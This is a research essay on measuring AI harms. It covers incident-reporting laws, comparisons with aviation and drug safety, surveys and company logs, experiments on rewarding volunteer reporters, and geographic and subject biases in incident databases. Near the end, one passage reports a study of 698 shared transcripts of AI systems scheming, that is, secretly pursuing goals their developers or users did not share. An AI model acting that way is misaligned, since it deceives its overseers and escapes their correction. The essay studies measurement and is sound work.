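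*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A similar bill cleared the same committee in September 2024, and Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no later action on it. H.R. 9333 will also lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A broader proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would set one national standard for incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it targets the largest developers and most advanced models.

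### Why companies avoid writing harm down

Someone who sues over a defective product must show that it caused harm. A company's own records of harm can supply that evidence, and the claimant's lawyers can demand them through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant documents. McGregor argued in June 2026 that this is why the companies that best understand AI failures are the most reluctant to document them.

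Recent cases have made the legal risk more concrete. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the result. Many companies keep user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as harm records without using the word "harm". Engineers can learn from these files, but the files add nothing to the public record.

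A legal duty to report doesn't remove this motive and may shift it to an earlier step. The European deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that never follows up a complaint may never face a deadline. Complaints are important for detection. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. A company that made complaining harder would therefore learn of fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

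One remedy is to give reports legal protection. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's *HR9477*, material created only to prepare such a report could not be used against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. A company that broke the rules could pay up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

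The word "only" is important. If an engineer emails a manager about a failing safeguard and the company later summarises the problem for the government, the summary would be protected, but a claimant could presumably still obtain the email. Victims would therefore lose little, but the company would still have a reason to discourage such emails.

McGregor suggests that companies have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. He argues that governments should start with security incidents, because sharing security flaws is already normal and less contentious. The first official records would then mostly concern attacks, and harms from chatbots' ordinary answers would be recorded later.

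### What pilots get for reporting

Aviation has offered people protection in return for reports since the mid-1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces the rules, so the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is run by the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and Wei and Heim note that the system has received more than 2 million of them.

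Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who breaks a rule has 10 days to send NASA a report. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot can prove the report was sent on time. The violation must have been unintentional. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows the pilot is not competent to fly, and it does not apply to pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA also may not use the reports as evidence against pilots, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

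NASA warns users of the database that nobody has verified the reports and that the number of reports on a topic cannot show how common the problem is. At most, the count is a lower bound. The immunity probably also skews which problems get reported. A pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude has a licence to protect by reporting it, while one who noticed a confusing chart would report it only out of goodwill. If the database has more reports of altitude errors than of confusing charts, part of the difference may come from what the FAA punishes.

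This approach has worked less well outside aviation. American railways have a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily, since they compete hard and already withhold technical details. Labour unions also help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and AI companies have almost no unions.

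ASRS also protects an individual from a regulator, whereas AI companies mainly fear lawsuits from the people they harm. The closest match to a pilot would be an engineer who reports a failing safeguard at their company. That engineer would need protection from their employer, and removing their name from the report might not be enough if only five people knew about the fault.

### How much a duty catches

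Drug safety shows the limits of requiring only companies to report. Manufacturers must pass on the serious side effects they hear about, but in many countries doctors can choose whether to report. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94 per cent, and it was still 85 per cent in studies of particular serious reactions.

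A manufacturer's duty to report a harm begins only when somebody tells it about the harm. If a company hears of 10 per cent of harms and reports every one, the record contains only 10 per cent of them. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers who had problems with products told the shop or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and a government agency 10 per cent. Chatbot makers may hear of more harms, because most of them also run the service, but this advantage will shrink as other companies build products on their models.

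A duty to report can also fail among people who saw the harm. American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, must track harm to patients. The health department's inspector general compared the hospitals' incident systems with harms that reviewers had found in patients' medical records. According to *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), staff had not reported 86 per cent of the events. In most of these cases, they had not thought of the event as something to report.

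Vague rules also let companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that answered American safety investigators with misleading language and denied that faults were safety-related. One later recalled cars for the fault in question. Some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. The phrase "loss of control" is similarly vague, so an AI developer could avoid reporting an event by, for example, describing it as misuse by a customer.

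Reporting of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft is far more complete. An estimated 91 per cent reach the FAA, through a system that Richard Dolbeer called "primarily voluntary" in the title of the 2015 study that produced the figure. A bird strike often leaves a dent or a carcass, and several people may notice it. At least ten other systems add reports to the central one. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and extra details for another 7 per cent.

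These figures come from different industries and methods, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of a legal duty to report. They do suggest that visible evidence and multiple witnesses affect reporting at least as much as a legal requirement does. Crashes of self-driving cars resemble bird strikes because sensors record them and other people see them. Harm from a private conversation with an AI is more like a drug side effect, which other people may not notice.

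Legal duties to report can still be useful. Device makers file about 90 per cent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database because the law requires it, although this figure does not measure the share of harms that are reported. Wei and Heim also cite a finding that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because the companies took more care.

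### Asking a sample of the public

A survey reaches people who would never have reported anything, and there can be many of them. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021), by Keith Anderson of the US Federal Trade Commission, found that 4.8 per cent of fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. Victims of voice-cloning scams may complain at similarly low rates, though the study covered fraud in general.

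Suppose researchers survey 10,000 randomly chosen adults in a country with 50 million, and 100 say that a scammer with a cloned voice took money from them in the past year. That implies about 500,000 victims, or between 400,000 and 600,000 after allowing for sampling error. If 4.8 per cent of victims complained to officials, there would be about 24,000 complaints. A database built on news stories might have a few dozen cases.

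Surveys can also measure exposure. Mengesha and colleagues cite a spring 2025 survey in which 52 per cent of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, chatbots designed for personal conversation, and 12 per cent used them for emotional support. In another, 32 per cent of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information by December 2025, twice the share a year earlier.

Surveys can overestimate rare harms, because a few mistaken answers can outnumber the real ones. If a harm affects 1 person in 1,000 and 1 per cent of the others wrongly say yes, about 11 people in 1,000 will report it, and the estimate will be eleven times too high. Many people can't tell whether a voice on the phone was cloned. A survey also can't reach people who have died, so it will miss deaths that follow conversations with an AI about suicide.

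### Company logs and the choice of measure

Company logs can capture harms in private conversations that users never mention to anyone. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm only because OpenAI had published figures on its users. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini.

A company that volunteers its figures also chooses what to measure. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users who send 100 million messages in a week, and 2,000 of them receive a total of 4,000 dangerous replies. The company can correctly report either that 0.2 per cent of users were affected or that 0.004 per cent of messages got a dangerous reply, a figure fifty times smaller. If users then send twice as many messages, mostly about homework, and the number of dangerous replies stays the same, the second figure halves even though just as many people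 are at risk.

A regulator could prescribe the measure. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how to analyse the data. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, and could use them to define the denominator.

The AI Office can also order companies under its supervision to give it access to their systems and keep relevant data. It can bring in outside auditors and seek fines for misleading answers. It mainly supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with AI on the largest online platforms and search engines, so national authorities supervise many smaller products.

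Inspecting logs would expose users' messages about illness or suicide to more strangers. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover identities from supposedly anonymous data. An inspector could instead give the company a fixed counting method, have it run the count, and then check a small random sample of conversations.

Logs also don't record what happens after a conversation ends. OpenAI's logs might have included the man's question about replacing table salt and an answer that mentioned bromide, but they would not have included his admission to hospital three months later.

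## What recognition, ranking and money do to volunteer reporting

AIID's leaderboard, Avicaching's points and curl's cash payments each depend on a guess about how people respond to rewards. A reward could bring in reports that nobody would otherwise have sent, move the same effort to other subjects, or bring in worse reports. Researchers have tested these possibilities on encyclopaedia editors, programmers, office workers and blood donors. None of those experiments involved reporting AI harm, so applying their results here means extrapolating from other kinds of work.

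### Awards and the number of contributions

Wikipedia editors can thank one another with a "barnstar", a small picture posted on the recipient's page. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) started with the most productive 1 per cent of the 144,120 people who had edited the English Wikipedia in the previous month. They excluded administrators and anyone who already had a barnstar, picked 200 of the rest at random and gave barnstars to half of them. They report that median productivity over the next 90 days was 60 per cent higher in the group with barnstars.

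The 60 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. Relative to their own work in the 30 days before the award, the median was 2.94 for editors with a barnstar and 2.21 for those without, a gap of only a third. The gap reaches 60 per cent only if both totals include those 30 days, which leaves 1.94 and 1.21 for the 90 days afterward. On that reading, the typical editor with a barnstar worked at about 65 per cent of the earlier daily pace, and the typical editor without one at 40 per cent. Some slowing was inevitable because the researchers had picked people at their busiest. The barnstar reduced the slowdown but did not make volunteers busier than before.

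Twelve of the editors with barnstars then received more barnstars from other people, compared with two editors in the control group. Those twelve had not done more work than the other winners. Receiving one visible award apparently makes an editor more likely to receive others, regardless of the work they have done since.

Even a single upvote can lead people to contribute more. Jiang (2025), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, studied 12,182 people who had recently posted a reasonable answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. About half of them, chosen at random, received one anonymous upvote, worth 10 points of reputation. Within 21 days, 30.5 per cent of them had answered another question, compared with 26.1 per cent of the others, and the gap lasted at least four months. Most of the difference came from people who posted one answer when they would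 otherwise have posted none. The effect was largest among people with 5 to 10 earlier answers and smaller among those with fewer or more.

Reputation on Stack Overflow also unlocks privileges, but the upvote doesn't seem to have worked by bringing people closer to one. It encouraged those it carried just past a threshold about as much as everyone else, even though they now faced a longer climb to the next. Jiang then fitted a model of users' decisions to the results and simulated removing each motive. The share of people contributing fell to 26 per cent of its usual level without the social motive, but only to 84 per cent without the privileges. These two figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the experiment itself also suggests that the social motive matters more. AIID has offered its best submitters the prospect of becoming editors, but a quick message telling people that an editor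 has used their report might do more.

### Who is still there a year later

Most volunteers leave early. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tried to keep newcomers on the German-language Wikipedia with an award called "Edelweiss with Star". Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, software and then a human check screened out vandals, advertisers and people who had barely edited. About 370 newcomers remained each month, and 150 of them, chosen at random, received the award. A group of respected editors sponsored it, and a public page listed the winners. The award carried no money, and the winners used pseudonyms, so it could hardly help anyone's career.

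Across 4,007 newcomers, 42 per cent of the winners edited again in the following month, compared with 35 per cent of the others. Gallus followed them for five quarters:

| Quarter after the award | Winners still active | Others still active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 47% |
| 2 | 34% | 31% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 26% | 23% |
| 5 | 21% | 20% |

The gap in the fifth quarter is small enough to be due to chance. Some winners also received another award in the first two quarters, so the first award may not be the only cause of the gaps in later quarters.

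Winners were also more willing to do dull work. In the first month, 19 per cent of them joined discussions about articles, compared with 13 per cent of the others. An incident database needs that kind of help to correct dates and decide whether two stories concern the same event.

An earlier study by Restivo and van de Rijt, which Gallus cites, warned that rewards could put off editors who did not yet feel part of the community. The Edelweiss came with a jury and a public list, which may explain why it worked on newcomers. But Scientific American's *What Makes Wikipedia's Volunteer Editors Volunteer?* raises the possibility that people who choose to write for one of the world's best-known websites are unusually fond of public praise, so the result may not carry over to AIID, which few people have heard of. Gallus also warns that awards lose their value if organisers hand out too many.

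### Points, rankings and accuracy

Neither Wikipedia experiment measured whether the extra edits were correct. Jiang did check quality, and found no significant difference between the two groups in the length of later answers, the scores other users gave them, or how often the asker accepted them.

Rankings raise more doubt, because they reward volume directly. Lee, Dugan and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on Motivational Feedback for Crowdsourced Workers*, tested them on an internal IBM website where employees matched Twitter accounts to colleagues. The site randomly assigned each new user to one of seven designs, which differed in what people saw about their own and others' contributions. Of 3,144 users, 437 completed at least one task in six months. The researchers then checked all 4,154 answers. These are the results for four of the designs, for each person who completed a task:

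| What the user saw | Tasks | Accuracy | Correct answers | Wrong or uncheckable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 6.0 | 75% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Own score, with levels | 11.6 | 89% | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Group total, with a leaderboard | 20.7 | 86% | 17.7 | 2.9 |
| Both | 14.5 | 60% | 8.8 | 5.8 |

In Lee and colleagues' study, a leaderboard alone produced about four times as many correct answers per person as no feedback. It did not encourage cheating, although they had expected game features to do so. Combining the leaderboard with levels produced the most errors. Some people in that group submitted many wrong answers, and one cheater said she had paid no attention to the task. The three designs that showed contributions without levels or rankings did worse than no feedback.

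The leaderboard did not bring in more people, as about 15 per cent of users completed a task whether they saw a ranking or nothing. Its advantage came from a few enthusiasts who completed many tasks. Only 71 people in the leaderboard group were active, so a handful could have determined both the volume and the accuracy of the group's work. AIID's submissions are similarly concentrated, with one person having sent more than half of them.

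The evidence from citizen science is thinner. In *Gamers, Citizen Scientists, and Data*, Prestopnik, Crowston and Wang compared two games they had built, in which players described moths in photographs, for instance by choosing the colour of a spot. One game gave points and a place on a leaderboard. The other was a science fiction adventure in which players earned imaginary money for each photograph. Accuracy was 79.2 per cent among 1,500 players of the points game and 77.5 per cent among 842 players of the adventure. A few adventure players rapidly and repeatedly clicked the first of seven answers. Players chose their own game, and there was no version without rewards, so the comparison can't show how points affect accuracy. The researchers also accepted any answer that was possible for the species, which raised both accuracy figures.

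Their points game did have a useful defence against cheating. Scientists had already described two of the photographs in each round, and the player's score depended on those two alone. Players learned which they were only at the end, so they had to take care over all of them. An AI incident database could do the same when it asks volunteers to classify news stories, by mixing in stories that experienced editors have already classified.

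Organisers can also improve accuracy without offering a reward. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (2019) describes a randomised trial in which some volunteers on the largest crowd-science platform were told what their work would contribute to, or what the task required. Both kinds of information made their contributions more accurate, though each person completed fewer of them in the same total time. A leaderboard of report counts encourages volunteers to work faster, but a database whose editors are short of time might prefer fewer, better reports.

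### What money changes

Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, argued in 1970 that paying blood donors would reduce the supply and make it less safe, because paid donors would have a reason to hide illnesses. Economists later tested the wider idea that payment makes people less willing to help.

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent pairs of Israeli secondary-school pupils from door to door to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1 per cent of their total, paid from the researchers' own funds, collected only 154. Pairs promised 10 per cent collected 219, still less than the unpaid pairs. In a separate experiment with university students answering test questions, a tiny payment per correct answer lowered scores, but a larger one raised them above the unpaid level. These results suggest that a token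 payment of a dollar or two per incident report could bring a database fewer reports than offering no payment.

Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) tested Titmuss's example in Sweden by offering some people about $7 to become blood donors. The offer cut the share of women who agreed by almost half but made no significant difference among men. When people could give the money to charity instead, the fall among women disappeared.

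Evidence from field studies is more favourable to payment. A 2013 review in *Science* by Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim covered 19 kinds of reward, such as gift cards, that blood services had offered donors. Eighteen of them increased donations, with little sign that the blood became less safe. Payment therefore does not always drive volunteers away. However, blood services test every donation in a laboratory, and editors cannot test a first-hand account of AI harm that way.

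Payment can also draw people away from some of the work. GitHub Sponsors lets the public pay open-source programmers. Jiang cites a 2023 study by Annamaria Conti and colleagues, which found that these payments diverted programmers from tasks that served the wider community. If AIID paid for new incidents, volunteers might stop adding better sources to old incidents.

The closest comparison of paid and unpaid people on one task comes from Planet Hunters, where volunteers search measurements of starlight for the brief dips that passing planets cause. Andrew Mao and colleagues (2013) gave the same task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them under several schemes. With a carefully designed task, paid workers could perform about as well as the volunteers, though the choice of scheme could trade quality for speed. Because people had chosen whether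 to volunteer or work for pay, the study is weak evidence of what would happen if Planet Hunters started paying its volunteers. It suggests that an organiser who pays should think harder about what to pay for than about whether paid people can do the work.

### The pull of the rare bird

Birders often travel to see a rarity that someone else has found. Many believe that the crowd then finds more rarities, which they call the Patagonia Picnic Table Effect after a roadside stop in Arizona where it supposedly happened. Laney, Hallman and colleagues tested this belief in *The influence of rare birds on observer effort and subsequent rarity discovery* (2021), using 119,623 eBird checklists from 273 events in the United States between 2008 and 2017. Each event began with the sighting of a species so rare that birders do not find it in the country every year. They compared checklists made within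 nine kilometres of the bird while it was there with checklists from the same area before and after.

When a whiskered tern appeared at Cape May Point in New Jersey in 2014, birders filed up to 161 lists in a day, compared with an average of 32 beforehand. But they found other rarities at the same rate as usual, about 8 per 1,000 lists, and the number found per day did not rise significantly. After the tern left, the number of lists fell below its earlier level. Laney and colleagues suggest that birders tire of a place once the rare bird has left. The season may also explain part of the drop, since migrating birds leave too.

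Praise can also narrow what people look for. In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, Burtch, He and colleagues (2022) anonymously gave Reddit's Gold Award to 905 randomly chosen users. The winners, especially new users, posted more often and at greater length, but they also repeated more of what they had already been doing. If an editor praises a volunteer's report about a deepfake, the volunteer might well look for more deepfakes.

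In an invented example of how this pull could affect a record of AI harms, volunteers spend 100 hours a month searching. They spend half on benefit decisions, where they find one new incident every 5 hours, and half on chatbots, where they find one every 10 hours. Then a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot fills the news, and the volunteers move 40 hours from benefit decisions to chatbots.

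| | Hours before | New incidents | Hours after | New incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit decisions | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Chatbots | 50 | 5 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 15 | 100 | 11 |

Reported chatbot incidents rise by 80 per cent and reported benefit incidents fall by 80 per cent, although neither harm has become more or less common. The total also falls, because volunteers now spend less time on benefit incidents, where an hour of searching finds more. Logs of search time would show this shift. Rewards for new incidents would add to the shift if volunteers think that editors or other readers value shocking cases more.

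The comparison with birds fails in one respect. A shocking story about AI can bring more cases to light, because it helps people recognise something that has already happened to them, whereas a crowd of birders does not make more rare birds appear. After reading about the man who ate sodium bromide, a doctor might ask the next confused patient about chatbots. The extra reports would be genuine and would make the record of that harm more complete, but the totals would still rise suddenly from a low, steady level.

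### People who report for nothing

Some of the best-known complaints about AI came from people who had no prize to win. Kingsley (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, summarises research with Rena Li and others on four cases in which Twitter users examined an algorithm together. In one, users complained about Twitter's cropping tool, which tended to centre white people and cut out Black people. In another, they uploaded photographs to ImageNet Roulette, an art project that labelled people's faces, and shared the results. In a third, Apple Card applicants compared their credit limits after a famous person complained, and asked whether Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer, was giving women less credit than men.

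Participation in these three cases surged right after the first complaints. Most people sent a single tweet, yet the operator or a public authority responded each time. New York's state government, for example, investigated Goldman Sachs. The fourth case, Portrait AI, was an app that turned selfies into nineteenth-century-style paintings. A few users said it changed people's race, but most people who shared their portraits made no such complaint. Neither journalists nor celebrities had raised the problem, and Kingsley suggests that users may not have been aware of it.

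Four cases can't prove what motivates people, and Li's team analysed users' posts rather than asking for their reasons. They could also study these cases only because the complaints were public. Still, people joined in when a complaint was already visible, they could add their own example and someone in power might act on it. This pattern fits a motive that leaderboards don't address. In three of the cases, anyone could test the system by uploading a picture. The Apple Card was harder to test because applicants saw only their own credit limits, so married couples had to compare theirs.

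People like these have one thing to report, so a ranking by number of reports offers them nothing. Most of AIID's submitters have also sent only one report. For them, small obstacles probably matter more than prizes. In a controlled study of a citizen science website, Jay, Dunne and colleagues found that 62 per cent more visitors contributed when they no longer had to register first, and data quality did not fall. Visitors could still sign up afterward to claim their work. Public credit requires a name, but a reporting scheme built around it should also ask for the name last, because a person harmed by a chatbot may never want to give one.

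### Likely effects on AI reports

| Incentive | Number of reports | Choice of subject | Accuracy | Staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks or an award | Modest rise, mainly from people who have already reported | More of whatever earned the praise | Probably little change | Longer, perhaps for a year |
| Leaderboard of reports | Large rise from a few people | Towards cases that are quick to find | Good if editors check, poor if people play for points | Holds the most competitive |
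| Payment per accepted report | Rises if the sum is large enough, may fall if it is tiny | Towards whatever the payer lists | Falls where editors cannot verify | May drop when payment ends |

The evidence is strongest for awards. Three randomised experiments, two of them with thousands of people, found that awards or votes kept volunteers contributing, and the result should carry over to the people who search news stories for AIID. The evidence for leaderboards is much weaker, and the best trial involved a simple matching task at one company. How much payment affects honest volunteers is unknown. The risk that payment attracts junk submissions is better established, because software projects have experienced it.

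These predictions apply only weakly to people reporting harm to themselves. How many of them report depends on shame, fear and whether they realise that AI was involved, and experiments with Wikipedia editors or programmers provide no evidence about those factors.

### A trial that could settle it

A trial would need four groups: no reward, a personal message of thanks with an occasional award, a public leaderboard, and payment for each accepted report. To detect a difference as large as the one Gallus found, between 35 and 42 per cent still active, each group needs

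n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 7.84 is the usual value for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The answer is about 750 per group, or 3,000 in all.

The leaderboard group would have to be larger because people on the same board react to one another. Organisers would split the group into separate boards of, say, 50 people. If 2 per cent of the variation in who stays lies between boards, the group needs about twice as many people, or 30 boards. That brings the total to roughly 3,750 people.

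AIID could not find them among its own newcomers, because its list of named submitters grew by only 27 between 2024 and spring 2026. Organisers would have to recruit elsewhere, perhaps through university courses like the one in which Feffer and colleagues had students submit missing incidents.

Every participant would classify a fixed set of news stories, including duplicates and stories that describe no incident. Experienced editors would have agreed on the correct answers in advance. Participants would also search for new incidents on subjects of their choice and log the time they spent. Editors would judge the submissions without knowing which group they came from. The organisers would count each person's correct and incorrect reports separately, because a percentage would not show whether someone had made one error or six. They would also record how much of the searching went to thinly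 covered languages and sectors.

After three months all rewards should stop, and the trial should continue for another three. If payment crowds out the wish to help, the paid group would report less than the group that never received anything. Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar lasting effect when they had Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness rose, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

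People who have been harmed need a separate test, because nobody can recruit them in advance. A chatbot company or a regulator could randomly vary what users see when they click to report a problem. Some would see a plain form, some a short account of what earlier reports had changed, and some an offer of payment. The company or regulator would then compare the share of each group who finish the report and attach the conversation.

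## Which harms go missing and whether the gaps can be estimated

A trial comparing rewards could show which brings in the most reports, but not how many harms still go unreported or how those harms differ from the ones on record. Ecologists have studied the same problem in wildlife records, and their results suggest which gaps to expect.

### Where birdwatchers go

Volunteers cover some parts of a city far better than others. Grade, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the use of semi-structured crowdsourced data to quantify inequitable access*, counted complete eBird checklists from ten years of birdwatching in greater Boston and Phoenix. They found 122,299 in Boston's 740 census tracts, the small areas for which the US government publishes population figures, and 17,779 in Phoenix's 861. In both cities, birders were most likely to have covered tracts with high incomes and a high share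 of white residents. Their models accounted for parks and other open space, so the pattern probably doesn't come only from wealthy areas having more places to watch birds.

Some of these gaps follow boundaries drawn in the 1930s, when a US federal agency graded city neighbourhoods from A ("best") to D ("hazardous"), partly by residents' race. *Historic residential segregation impacts biodiversity data availability disparately* (Ellis-Soto and Chapman, 2026) compared 58.9 million records of animals, plants and fungi from 195 cities. Former A areas had more records for their size than former D areas in all nine groups of species, even after adjustment for population density, vegetation, open space and water. The estimated number of species differed between the grades only for birds. But the estimates for insects and fungi were unrealistically low because there were so few records, so they can't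 establish that the areas are equally rich in wildlife.

The data could not show why people record less wildlife in former D areas. Greener neighbourhoods may attract visitors, or residents of D areas may have less time to record wildlife or may not upload what they see.

Volunteers also favour places that are easy to reach. *DivShift* (Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) examined about 7.3 million iNaturalist photographs of plants from the west coast of North America. Over 90 per cent came from land that people had heavily modified, which makes up about 37 per cent of the region. About 6 per cent came from wilderness, which makes up about 48 per cent.

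Tracking devices offer an independent check on volunteers' records because they transmit an animal's position whether or not anyone is watching. *Satellite Tracking and Citizen Science Provide Complementary Insights* compared sightings of migrating eastern buzzards with the routes of ten rescued birds carrying satellite tags. The tagged birds mostly crossed savanna and cropland, while the sightings came more often from towns and places near water, though the rescued birds may not travel as others do.

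Birders also go where they expect to find birds. *EBird*, a University of Oregon page, describes research that measures how much eBird members value seeing more species by the extra travel costs they accept. *A Case for Context in Quantitative Ecology* (McCaslin, 2024) found that birding activity and the number of bird species rose together in Raleigh and Durham, North Carolina. Accounting for this link changed the estimate of how bird diversity varies with income.

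Popular sites can then become more popular. In Fresno, California, McCaslin found that eBird's "hotspots" were more likely than eBird records overall to be in areas with many white residents. Hotspots in those areas also gathered more checklists than those in more diverse areas. A hotspot map may therefore send birders to the areas that already have the most records.

A common remedy is to keep only a random selection of the checklists from crowded areas. McCaslin tried this and found that it did not reduce the bias, because communities of colour and low-income communities had gaps that no selection of existing checklists could fill. The Oregon researchers instead surveyed the general public about their knowledge of eBird and used the answers to correct a model based on members' choices. Researchers could similarly survey people to learn whether they would know where to report harm from AI,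 and which groups would not.

Uneven coverage can also make unrelated things appear related, as Grade and colleagues warn. Suppose a city has 100 neighbourhoods, half of them wealthy and half poor, and half of each group has many birds. Birders visit every neighbourhood that is wealthy or has many birds, so they skip the 25 that are poor and have few. In their records, all 25 poor neighbourhoods have many birds, compared with half of the 50 wealthy ones. Poor areas then appear better for birds, although wealth made no difference.

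A database of AI harms could produce the same illusion. If reporters covered a harm only when it was severe or involved a famous company, every recorded harm from an obscure company would be severe. Obscure companies would then look more dangerous than they are.

### What a photograph or a headline favours

Volunteers' tools also affect which species they record. Callaghan, Poore and colleagues (2021), in *Large-bodied birds are over-represented in unstructured citizen science data*, compared iNaturalist, where people usually need a photograph, with complete checklists from eBird, where they can identify a bird by its song. For each of 507 American species, they used the eBird total to predict the number of iNaturalist records, then looked at which species had more or fewer than predicted.

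Large birds and birds that gather in flocks had more iNaturalist records than predicted. Common species may also have had more, but the evidence was weaker, and bright colours made no detectable difference. In New York State, the most under-recorded species included the marsh wren and several flycatchers, which birders identify largely by ear. The American crow was also on that list despite its size, so the ease of taking a useful photograph seems to matter as well as size. These biases were modest, as eBird totals accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation between species in iNaturalist totals. eBird has its own biases, so the comparison can't show how far either platform's totals are from the true numbers of birds.

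News coverage is much more selective about AI harms. Mengesha and colleagues sort harms by how likely they are to enter a database. The most likely, such as a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, and have an English-speaking victim with the means to complain. Bias cases that reach the courts have a moderate chance of being recorded, and slow, spread-out harms to poor or remote communities have a low chance.

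*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that 424 of the 905 incidents in AIAAIC in May 2024, or 46.9 per cent, concerned the United States alone. The United Kingdom had 6.5 per cent, China 5.9 per cent and India 2.3 per cent. Since India has about four times as many people as the United States, the United States had roughly 80 times as many recorded incidents per person as India. Heavier use of AI probably explains some of the gap, but these counts can't show how much.

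AIID had no country field, but the eight news sites with the most reports in it, led by the Guardian, all publish mainly in English. A harm that only a Hindi newspaper covered would get into the database only if a contributor read Hindi or happened to search in it.

The choice of database affects the coverage of subjects as much as the coverage of countries. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, taking 1,143 from the OECD's monitor (AIM), 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. They removed duplicates, so AIID may have held more than 47 of these cases, but a researcher who relied on it alone would still probably have missed most of them.

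Some harms rarely become news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, argue that news stories favour harms that are novel, emotive, centred on a person or easy to measure. They instead searched more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that were related to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers or users do not share.

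Shaffer Shane and colleagues also checked whether growing interest could explain the trend. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. The gap suggests a real increase, although it could arise if people became more likely to post screenshots of odd behaviour than to discuss scheming in general. Their method also covers only people who choose to post on X.

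### Dividing by use

In the chatbot study described earlier, Mengesha and colleagues divided the number of harmful conversations by the number of all conversations in which American users sought support over suicide or self-harm. Estimating both numbers took several steps.

The researchers estimated how many Americans use AI chatbots each week. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18 per cent were in the United States. To include rival products, the researchers then divided by OpenAI's share of visits to AI chatbots, which fell from about 75 to 60 per cent. For January 2024 this gives 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million Americans a week. By December 2025 the figure was 243 million.

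The researchers then used a figure from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that percentage to 34 million people gives about 50,000 conversations a week. The researchers used the same percentage for every company in both years.

To estimate the share of these conversations that went badly, the researchers then used OpenAI's grades of its models' replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From OpenAI's charts and comparisons, they estimated that 60 per cent of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October to December.

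| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

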